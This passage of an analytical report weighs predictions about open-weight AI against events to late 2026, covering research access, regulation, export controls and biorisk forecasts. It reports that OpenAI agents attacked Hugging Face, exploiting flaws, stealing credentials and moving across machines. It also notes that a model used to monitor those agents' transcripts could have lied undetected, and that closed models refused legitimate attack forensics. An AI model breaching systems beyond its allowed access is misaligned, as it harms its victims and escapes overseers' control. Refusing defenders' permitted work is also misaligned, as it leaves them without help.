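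Cotra thinks alignment and interpretability research on open models can "potentially transfer" to closed ones, and that most of the world can take part in such research only because open models exist. But she thinks the strongest models are by far the most dangerous at any given time, and those are closed. Better open models reduce this problem but don't remove it. In their later paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Few universities have the machines to do such research on a model as large as Kimi K3.

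There doesn't seem to be a published count of safety papers by type of model studied. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six universities, and notes that companies increasingly keep their findings internal. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* covers AI research in general. Of 277,735 papers posted between December 2022 and August 2026, 5,649 mentioned Llama in the title or abstract, more than any other open model. A paper can mention a model without using it, and the count leaves out closed models, so it can't show how much research depends on open weights.

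Researchers seem to keep using old models. In the third quarter of 2026, Llama still accounted for 1.92 percent of papers and Qwen for 1.30 percent, although Meta had replaced Llama with a closed flagship in April. Using old models makes new results easier to compare with earlier ones, but it also means some research is falling further behind the models people worry about.

The prediction that open weights would speed safety research is **partly borne out**. Open weights have let outsiders run useful experiments that closed models don't allow, including work on safeguards. But nobody has measured how much they have sped up the field as a whole, and some of the most important work on leading models still happens inside the companies that own them. A count of safety papers by model type would help measure this, especially if it recorded which findings researchers had confirmed on leading closed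 models.

### How Hugging Face investigated the attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 became openness advocates' favourite example of defence. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software. The attacker then stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of machines. Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts helped the company notice the attack.

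Staff then had to work out what the attacker had done. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical report, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, between 9 and 13 July. Most failed, but investigators had to separate them from the ones that did damage.

When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", Forlini reported. To analyse an attack, an investigator has to give the model real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish this from an attempt to hack someone. Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's open model, GLM-5.2, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the attacker's encrypted code, and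 Hugging Face said AI let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

People disagree about how much GLM-5.2 did to stop the attack. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the company was "able to contain it very quickly using this model", according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face had already begun containing and analysing the attack with open models when the two companies' teams connected. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the later reports by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood Research, saw no evidence that open models had provided "any significant real-time defense". ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* concluded that GLM-5.2 helped mostly after the attack. These accounts may be compatible, because the analysis showed which credentials the attacker had touched.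 It could therefore have helped the company shut the attacker out for good, even if it didn't interrupt the attack.

Hugging Face hosts open models and benefits when people use them, but it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models. It recommended that companies choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Nvidia went further and within two weeks had formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, with more than 40 members. Platformer judged the alliance to be mostly a lobbying effort. It also reported that the Trump administration had required American developers to limit their models' hacking abilities before release. If so, government policy partly caused the refusals.

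The problem can also be solved without publishing weights. By 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. A company that already had approval might not have needed GLM-5.2, except to keep its data private.

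Patel also suggested that open models could provide an independent check on the leading companies' AI. METR's investigation shows why this might be useful. Cotra said her team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the agents' transcripts, and would not have noticed if it had lied. There is no sign that it did, and a closed model from another company would also have been independent. Cotra doubts that open models can keep leading systems in check, because she expects them to be much less capable. But she suggested that the United States and China might one day both trust an open model to inspect their AI projects, if both had audited its training.

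### A head start for approved defenders

Supporters of restricted access want trusted defenders to use the strongest closed models before everyone else gets similar ones. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, which AISI describes as time to prepare. If a developer published the weights of its best model immediately, every defender could use it, but so could attackers.

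Which works better depends partly on where the flaws are, and OpenAI's agents exploited both kinds in July. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product that JFrog sells to many organisations. OpenAI reported the flaw and JFrog fixed it. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for an updated version credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws. A fix like this protects every customer who installs it, even if only a few approved people had access to the model that found the flaw.

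The flaws were in Hugging Face's own data-processing software. Approved experts checking widely used products would probably not have looked there, so Hugging Face needed a capable model itself. Far more organisations are in this position than any company can easily vet, which is a good argument for broad access. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, which gave security companies the model before the public, is a compromise.

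### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The signatories of the July letter argued that defenders need advanced AI because attackers already use it. They didn't say outright that defenders would gain more than attackers. Nvidia added in a blog post, quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), that defenders who can't run advanced AI themselves are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most". The argument is strong if attackers would have similar models anyway, as they did in the Hugging Face case, but much weaker if the release gives them the ability.

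The letter's main example is cybersecurity, while Amodei's is biology, so they can both be right. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day. Amodei argues that defence against an AI-assisted virus attack would take years, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme, as evidence. The first vaccines were ready within a year, but making and distributing enough for everyone took much longer, and an AI model that designs a vaccine faster won't remove most of that delay.

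His argument still depends on the attack being easy. In Hong and colleagues' trial, few beginners completed the laboratory work, even with AI and all the necessary equipment. Defenders can also stop some attacks before they begin, for example by securing the machines that print DNA, as Howard proposed.

Amodei wants safety tests before release to settle the question. Such tests can show what a model would let an attacker do, but not how quickly hospitals or software users would respond. For software, the most useful data would be a record of serious flaws found with AI, listing the model used and when each flaw was discovered, when it was repaired, when most users had installed the repair, and when it was first attacked. If users usually installed repairs before attacks began, and many of the flaws had been found with open models, the signatories would have a strong case. For biology, researchers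 could give the same open model to teams working on harmless versions of an attack and to teams working on detection and treatment, and compare how much time it saved each. They would then need to add the time it takes to make and distribute the treatment.

The prediction that broad access would help defenders more than attackers is **untested**, because nobody has collected the data needed to compare the two sides' gains. Open models have helped some defenders, including Hugging Face and Tenzai, which won a hacking contest using Z.ai's models. They have also helped the attackers who used DeepSeek.

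## Whether regulation would kill open-source AI

Openness advocates also warned that regulation might kill open-source AI before it was clear whether open models helped attackers or defenders more. They expected developers to stop publishing weights, either because the law would hold them responsible for models they no longer controlled or because small teams couldn't afford to comply.

Most of these warnings were about draft laws. Legislators rewrote some and never passed others, so it matters which text a speaker had in mind. A forecast about a bill that failed is untested, even if it now looks far-fetched.

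### The European AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament backed a version of the AI Act that imposed duties on developers of large general-purpose models, even those who released their models under open-source licences. Later that month LeCun and executives from more than 150 companies, including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter saying the draft "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". They expected innovative companies to move abroad and investors to pull their money out of European AI.

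Hugging Face, GitHub and several open-source groups made a narrower case in a joint paper in July, arguing that requirements such as outside audits suited companies selling a product but would be impractical for volunteers and small research teams. That autumn Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, warned that the Act could kill the company.

The EU AI Act, which became law in August 2024, has lighter requirements for open models. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence, along with information about its design and use, don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires. They still have to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. In July 2025 the European Commission explained that a licence doesn't count as free if it bans commercial use or sets special terms for companies with many users,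 which rules out Llama's licence.

The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, whether or not the weights are public. The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

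Mistral survived and raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties began. In December it released Mistral Large 3, its largest open model so far, under a licence that allows commercial use. In late 2026 a PYMNTS headline listed Mistral and Kimi among the open models matching frontier models. Mistral has kept some of its models closed, but it started doing so in February 2024, before the Act became law.

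The prediction that the Act would kill Mistral has not come true. The wider fear that it would end open release in Europe has not come true either, although the Commission has had the power to impose fines for only four months.

In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Meta wouldn't sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. He predicted that the code would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. Meta still had to obey the Act, but had to show compliance another way. Kaplan gave no date or measure for his forecast, so it is **untested**.

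Meta's release of Llama 3.2 in September 2024 is better evidence for the pessimists. The licence did not grant people and companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that process images. Meta had blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported at the time that the company was worried about Europe's privacy law, which limits training on personal data, rather than the AI Act. European regulation did keep Europeans from legally using an open model, but the forecasts of 2023 were about the AI Act.

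### Biden's executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. It also commissioned a study of open weights. Within days, Andreessen Horowitz, LeCun, Mistral's Arthur Mensch and others wrote to Biden, warning that the order's broad definitions could burden small companies and open-source developers with rules meant for technology giants.

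The Commerce Department's study, published in July 2024, recommended that the government monitor open models for risks but not restrict them. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B the same month. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The letter's warning of harm to open source is **not borne out**, but the order was a weak test because no open model is known to have reached its threshold.

The same is true of later models. Meta published the figure for Llama. The other figures are estimates by Epoch AI, including one that ChinaTalk cites for the largest Chinese models.

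| Model | FLOP used in training | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Largest Chinese models, October 2026 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, but its training compute falls below even the European threshold. Developers who train efficiently can therefore publish strong models without triggering the heavier duties, unless regulators designate a model individually.

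### California's SB 1047

The fiercest argument was over SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut the model down. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

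LeCun made the boldest prediction, writing on X in June 2024 that making developers liable for other people's misuse would "certainly stop the distribution of open source AI platforms" and kill the whole AI ecosystem, including academic research. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, argued that legislators should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and that the bill would discourage people from releasing open models. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill on similar grounds and warned that it would hurt start-ups.

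Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would "stifle our open-source community" and hamper academic research. She expected programmers to hesitate before building on a model that its developer might have to shut down. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up.

Legislators had already dealt with part of Li's objection. In June they limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, so Meta would not have had to switch off a Llama model on someone else's computer. In August, partly in response to Anthropic, they dropped a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for lying about compliance, and made it harder for the state to sue before any harm occurred. They also made anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a large model responsible for the result.

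These changes did not resolve LeCun's concern about liability. A developer would still have had to take reasonable care over what others might do with a published model, and anyone can remove its refusals. A cautious lawyer might well have advised a company not to release a model above the threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Because the bill never became law, the forecasts by LeCun, Ng, Li and Andreessen Horowitz are **untested**. LeCun's "certainly" is still hard to defend, because the bill would not have covered any of the models in the table.

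### The state laws that passed

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers above it have to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require a shutdown mechanism or make developers liable for what other people do with their weights.

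New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows a similar model. It was signed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

American developers kept releasing open models after SB 53 took effect, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Amazon's Ergo. There is no well-known case of a company withholding weights because of a state safety law. LeCun's prediction is **not borne out** if applied to SB 53, but he made it about a much stricter bill. Forecasts about New York's law are **untested** until it takes effect.

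The American government's strongest action against particular models targeted closed ones. In June 2026, it ordered foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off because officials feared that hostile users could get past the models' safeguards. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to cooperate more closely.

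The government could do this only because Anthropic controlled access to both models. With an open model, it would have had to act before release. That is a reason to expect any future restriction on open weights to come early and be based on incomplete evidence.

### China's draft export controls

China's government was the first to propose requiring licences to export the weights of leading open models. Openness advocates had been warning about other governments. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. They would ban the export of six, including tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The other 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

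The proposed licences would cover a large model's weights, source code, design and training methods. A model would need to meet only one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations

ChinaTalk points out that the ranking could be for performance, safety, usage or training efficiency, and that the draft doesn't name a ranking body. A fairly weak model that many people use could therefore qualify. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on sensitive "important data", but ChinaTalk and the law firm treat the data rule as separate.

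The parameter test matters most for Chinese developers. Many of their models use only a small part of the network for each token, which saves computing power. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but activates 71 billion per token, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). Training takes roughly six FLOP per active parameter per token, so if Alibaba trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3-Max, the total would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (6 × 71 billion × 36 trillion). That is less than a sixth of China's FLOP threshold, but the model still exceeds the threshold of two trillion parameters.

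The ministries also promised to make open release easy. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Global Times, says developers who open-source AI will get automatic licences, with "immediate approval upon filing". Weights that are already public would be exempt, as would access through apps and APIs. But Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute cited by Shivam, found it unclear what the promise would mean in practice. Colville thought the rules might stop Chinese developers from offering their best open models through foreign cloud companies, or delay them.

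Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), published five days after the consultation closed on 15 November, still described the list as a proposal. One part has been in force since 16 October, requiring exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry. Akin says it is still unsettled which activities they must register. ChinaTalk thinks a question on the registration form about exports made without a contract may be aimed at open-source releases.

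The ministry says it wants to stop people from using AI to attack infrastructure and government systems. The controls would also give Beijing a bargaining chip, because many foreign companies depend on Chinese models. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is "making clear that it can". Whether the rules will reduce open releases is **untested**.

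### Why Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, a month after the draft appeared, and did not publish its weights. It promised smaller open models from the same series, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Alibaba had published the weights of its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, in August, so Qwen4-Max may be the first model whose weights were withheld because of the export controls.

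Alibaba may have withheld the weights because the law required it to, because it feared a law that might be coming, or because it thought it would make more money by keeping them.

Legal duty is the weakest of the three. The licence requirement was only a proposal, and the rule in force required registration, not permission. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after registration began, even though that model, at roughly three trillion parameters, is larger than Alibaba's.

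Fear of future law is a more plausible explanation. Alibaba released the weights of its flagship model before the draft rules appeared, but kept its next flagship closed afterwards. Smaller models are less likely to need a licence. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models after the government's proposal. But the exemption for public weights also gave developers a reason to release models quickly. ChinaTalk expected some to release large models before the rules became final, and Moonshot's timing fits that prediction at least as well as Alibaba's timing fits a fear of regulation.

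The commercial explanation has the most evidence, because Alibaba had been withholding its biggest models for years. 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* traces the practice to 2024, when the company offered Qwen-Max only through its own services. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reports that Qwen3-Max was also closed when it came out in September 2025. Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model that Alibaba opened.

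Six months before the draft, *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reported that Alibaba was reserving its most capable models for paying customers. The company had set a target of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years, and it launched three models in one week without releasing their weights. Alibaba may have released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max mainly because Moonshot had published Kimi K3 about two weeks earlier. By November, Alibaba claimed to have beaten Moonshot's newest model in coding tests, which gave it a competitive model to sell.

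Alibaba hasn't publicly explained the decision, and it could have had more than one reason. If the ministries start granting automatic licences and Alibaba then publishes the weights, fear of the law will look like a better explanation than commercial choice, but the reverse will be true if it keeps the weights private.

The same three explanations can be applied to other models.

| Withheld weights | Legal duty | Fear of law | Commercial choice |
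|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 image models, EU only (2024) | Doubtful: no regulator had banned the release | Strong: Meta gave unpredictable regulation as its reason | Possible: withholding them put pressure on regulators |
| Muse Spark, worldwide (April 2026) | None known | Weak | Strong: Meta had spent heavily to catch up |
| Qwen4-Max, worldwide (November 2026) | Weak: registration only | Possible | Strong: most earlier Max models were closed |
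| Leading American laboratories' older models | None known | Weak | Strong: the Manhattan Institute says they fear distillation |

Regulation probably delayed or blocked some releases, and Llama is the clearest case. But the companies that withheld their best models everywhere had good commercial reasons to do so even without new laws.

### Whether the warnings prevented the harm

Openness advocates can reply that the laws did little damage because lawmakers heeded their warnings. Some evidence supports this. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act covered open models. After companies and open-source groups objected, the final Act exempted many of those models from some of its duties. France, which wanted to protect Mistral, pressed for lighter rules in the last months of negotiation. California legislators narrowed the shutdown requirement after open-source developers complained.

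This shows that the warnings persuaded legislators, but a false prediction can be as persuasive as a true one. The reply also doesn't work for forecasts about the final texts. Kaplan, for example, objected to the code of practice after the EU had written the exemptions into law.

The European exemption provides a partial test, since it doesn't cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Qwen3.8-Max activates 95 billion parameters per token, so if Alibaba trained it on as much text as Qwen3-Max, it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice that threshold. Alibaba published the weights anyway, less than two weeks after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. But a Chinese company may worry less about European fines than Mistral would.

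Amodei's warning about AI-assisted attacks is untested because companies added guardrails. Warnings about draft laws that legislators then softened are likewise untested. Nobody knows how many developers would have stopped releasing models under the Parliament's 2023 text or the first version of SB 1047.

### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a law on open weights. Representative Gabe Evans introduced a bill to promote them, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models and identify what prevents companies from adopting them. A House subcommittee approved the bill five days later, according to his office's announcement, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The bill would also require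 regular public warnings about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* called this a double standard.

Other bills could make open release harder, and the Democrats, who won both houses in November, are likely to press for safety legislation. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits from developers of the most capable models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two authors is rewriting it to override only less strict state laws. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a ban on software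 meant to bypass AI safety controls, which could cover the tools people use to stop open models from refusing requests.

Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would come closest to testing what LeCun and Li predicted. It would require covered developers to remain technically able to shut down their AI systems, but no developer can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. California's legislators solved this problem in 2024 by exempting copies outside the developer's control. If Congress applied the requirement to open models without a similar exemption, developers could comply only by keeping their weights private.

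## Predictions that cannot yet be scored

LeCun's forecast that SB 1047 would stop the release of open models is untested because the bill never became law. Many of the most serious predictions on both sides also can't be graded yet, for several reasons.

| Why it resists grading | Restriction advocates | Openness advocates |
|---|---|---|
| The condition has not occurred | Sutskever: if AI becomes "unbelievably potent", open-sourcing it will make no sense | LeCun: SB 1047 would end the distribution of open models |
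| The threshold is undefined or has moved | Seger and colleagues: the risks of releasing some "highly capable" models may outweigh the benefits | The July 2026 letter: "premature restrictions" would stifle competition |
| The event is rare | Hinton: one person with AI could start a pandemic | Howard: concentrated control of AI would end in violence |
| The prediction changed behaviour | Amodei: AI could enable biological attacks without guardrails, which companies then added | Open-source groups: the draft AI Act was impractical for small teams, so legislators added exemptions |

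Some predictions belong in several rows. Howard's forecast, for example, concerns a rare event and depends on governments requiring licences, and he didn't say how concentrated power would have to become for the forecast to count as correct.

The level of capability at which people predict models will be too dangerous to release has moved more than once. According to Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, many people expected models to reach it somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4, because of disinformation. The harm they feared didn't follow. But the same article says open image models crossed the threshold for sexual deepfakes long ago, so some of these thresholds were real. If someone expected disaster at GPT-4's level and now expects it at a higher one, the earlier forecast should count as a failure.

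A threshold can also move for good reasons. Concordia AI and Z.ai argue in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that how much risk is acceptable depends on how much harm society can absorb when a model is released. A model might be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable next year, once companies have fixed their software. This is sensible advice for a developer, but it also lets a forecaster explain any failed prediction by saying that society was more resilient than expected. To rule out that excuse, the forecaster would have to say beforehand how to measure resilience.

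Predictions are also hard to score when they change behaviour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of the world's population. If they are right, the pessimists' forecast may fail partly because governments came to share the pessimists' fears. One remedy is to make two forecasts, one assuming that people act on the warning and one assuming that they don't, as the institute did for biological risk.

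### The biorisk study

In July 2025 the institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which it called the largest study yet of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Of the experts, 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 percent had doctorates.

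The institute asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change in 13 scenarios about what AI could do. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test.

| Scenario | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
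| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Experts gave the 0.4 percent estimate for the influenza scenario, where safeguards removed about nine tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). It is easy to misread as the 1.5 percent estimate after safeguards.

The estimate also depends on leading models being closed by law and protected against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its refusals, and on major economies making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Restriction advocates can cite it because it assumes closed weights. But Howard also wanted to secure DNA synthesis, and a combined figure can't show how much of the reduction would come from closing the weights. The assumption of closed weights doesn't hold in late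 2026, when anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040, and the median forecast for the virology test was after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025, months after the survey. The timing forecast is **not borne out**, because AI reached this level roughly five years early.

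### What happened once AI passed the test

The condition has been met, but a later survey by the same institute gives a reason to hesitate before putting the risk at 1.5 percent a year now. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts they collected from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists around the time of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. By then o3 had passed the virology test, yet the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 percent. After 65 of the 77 learned how little AI had helped beginners in the trial, their median fell to 0.2 percent.

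These were different people, a larger share of them generalists, so the two surveys aren't strictly comparable. The definition now also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the estimates slightly. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that passing this test makes an epidemic five times as likely. Perhaps many respondents hadn't heard that AI had passed it, or perhaps people took the test less seriously once a model could pass it and nothing terrible had happened, which would be another case of a threshold moving.

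The estimates behind the median also varied widely. In the later survey, the middle half ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a factor of 200. Virologists' forecasts of the trial were the least accurate. Their median forecast was that 40 percent of beginners with AI would finish the core tasks. Superforecasters expected 16 percent, and the result was 5.2 percent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which summarises a workshop on the subject, describes checking such estimates against reality as an unsolved problem.

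Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk of an outbreak if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and 25 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 5 percent of those with only the internet. The median estimate rose to 0.7 percent, or to 1.3 percent if half of the AI group succeeded. This is a better condition than a written test score because a laboratory result is closer to the danger, and everyone will be able to see whether it happens. But the forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in a 2030 trial.

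*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets a similar condition. If AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also produced significant results in a study of how an attacker would operate, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Because such an epidemic could kill millions, the paper puts the expected toll at about 10,000 deaths a year. People therefore worry about these risks even though the percentages are small, but a few years of observation is a poor way to check the estimates, since an epidemic would be unlikely in that time even if they were right.

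### Why quiet years settle little

Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 1.5 percent. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 0.997 on the lower estimate and 0.985 on the higher one. Each such year therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the higher estimate by 0.985/0.997, or about 0.988.

The table shows how this changes the view of an observer who at first thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right. It assumes that the risk stays the same every year.

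| Quiet years | Odds for 1.5% against 0.3% are multiplied by | Observer's confidence in 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 49.7% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 49.1% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 47.0% |
| 30 | 0.70 | 41.0% |
| 91 | 0.33 | 24.9% |

Three years without an epidemic barely change the observer's mind, and it takes about 91 to cut the odds to a third of their starting value. One epidemic would multiply the odds by five (1.5/0.3), enough to offset about 133 years without one, but only if investigators agreed that people had caused it. Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so even a human-caused epidemic wouldn't by itself show that AI was involved, let alone an open model.

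Strictly speaking, the quiet years so far don't test these forecasts at all, because the forecasts were for 2028.

Openness advocates therefore can't claim much from the absence of an epidemic since 2023. Restriction advocates need other evidence, such as laboratory trials, if they want people to act on a forecast that would take a lifetime to refute. By the same calculation, ten peaceful years after a government introduced licensing would be weak evidence against Howard's warning of violence.

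Quiet periods are more informative when the predicted event is expected to happen often. As an example with invented numbers, one person puts the yearly chance of a major cyberattack using an open model at 60 percent, and another puts it at 20 percent. Each year without such an attack halves the odds favouring the higher estimate over the lower one (0.4/0.8). After three such years, the odds are an eighth of what they were at the start.

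### Monitoring instead of restriction

Governments have to decide what to do long before 91 years have passed. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people vulnerable.

In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the study of open weights that Biden had commissioned (NTIA, 2024). The agency considered restricting weights and promoting openness, but chose to monitor the risks while preparing to respond. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at that time, but also too little evidence to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate.

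NTIA wanted the government to keep a list of specific risks, each with early-warning indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. If an indicator crossed its threshold, the government would consider acting. It might restrict access to the weights, or it might instead control dangerous materials or improve email filters. Restricting the weights would require "significant evidence of risk".

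The main early warning would come from closed models, since open ones tend to reach the same capabilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway" and advised the government to measure it, because a restriction works best if imposed before anyone has published a model with the capability. It also cautioned against relying on model size. Biden's order had mentioned models with tens of billions of parameters, but Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 soon beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

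NTIA weakened its advice by leaving the government to set the thresholds. It said the marginal risks should "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits but gave no number. It also acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after models with the dangerous capability existed.

Nobody can say whether the trigger has been reached, because the government never published the thresholds. Without them, monitoring has in practice meant not restricting release. The early warnings about biology and hacking have grown stronger since 2024. American officials have collected some of the evidence NTIA wanted, for instance by testing Kimi K3, but their voluntary testing programme leaves out Chinese open-weight models. Zhang also finds no clear mechanism for moving from worrying results to a restriction.

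Governments would also have little time to act. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, whereas NTIA's own study came out nine months after Biden commissioned it. A similar study started when a closed model first showed a dangerous skill would probably finish after people could download an open model with the same skill. The advice assumes that a government which monitors open models can act in time, and that assumption is **untested**.

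### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes using the delay differently in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts most of the case for restriction, agreeing that advanced AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society isn't ready. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had defended in a paper shortly before.

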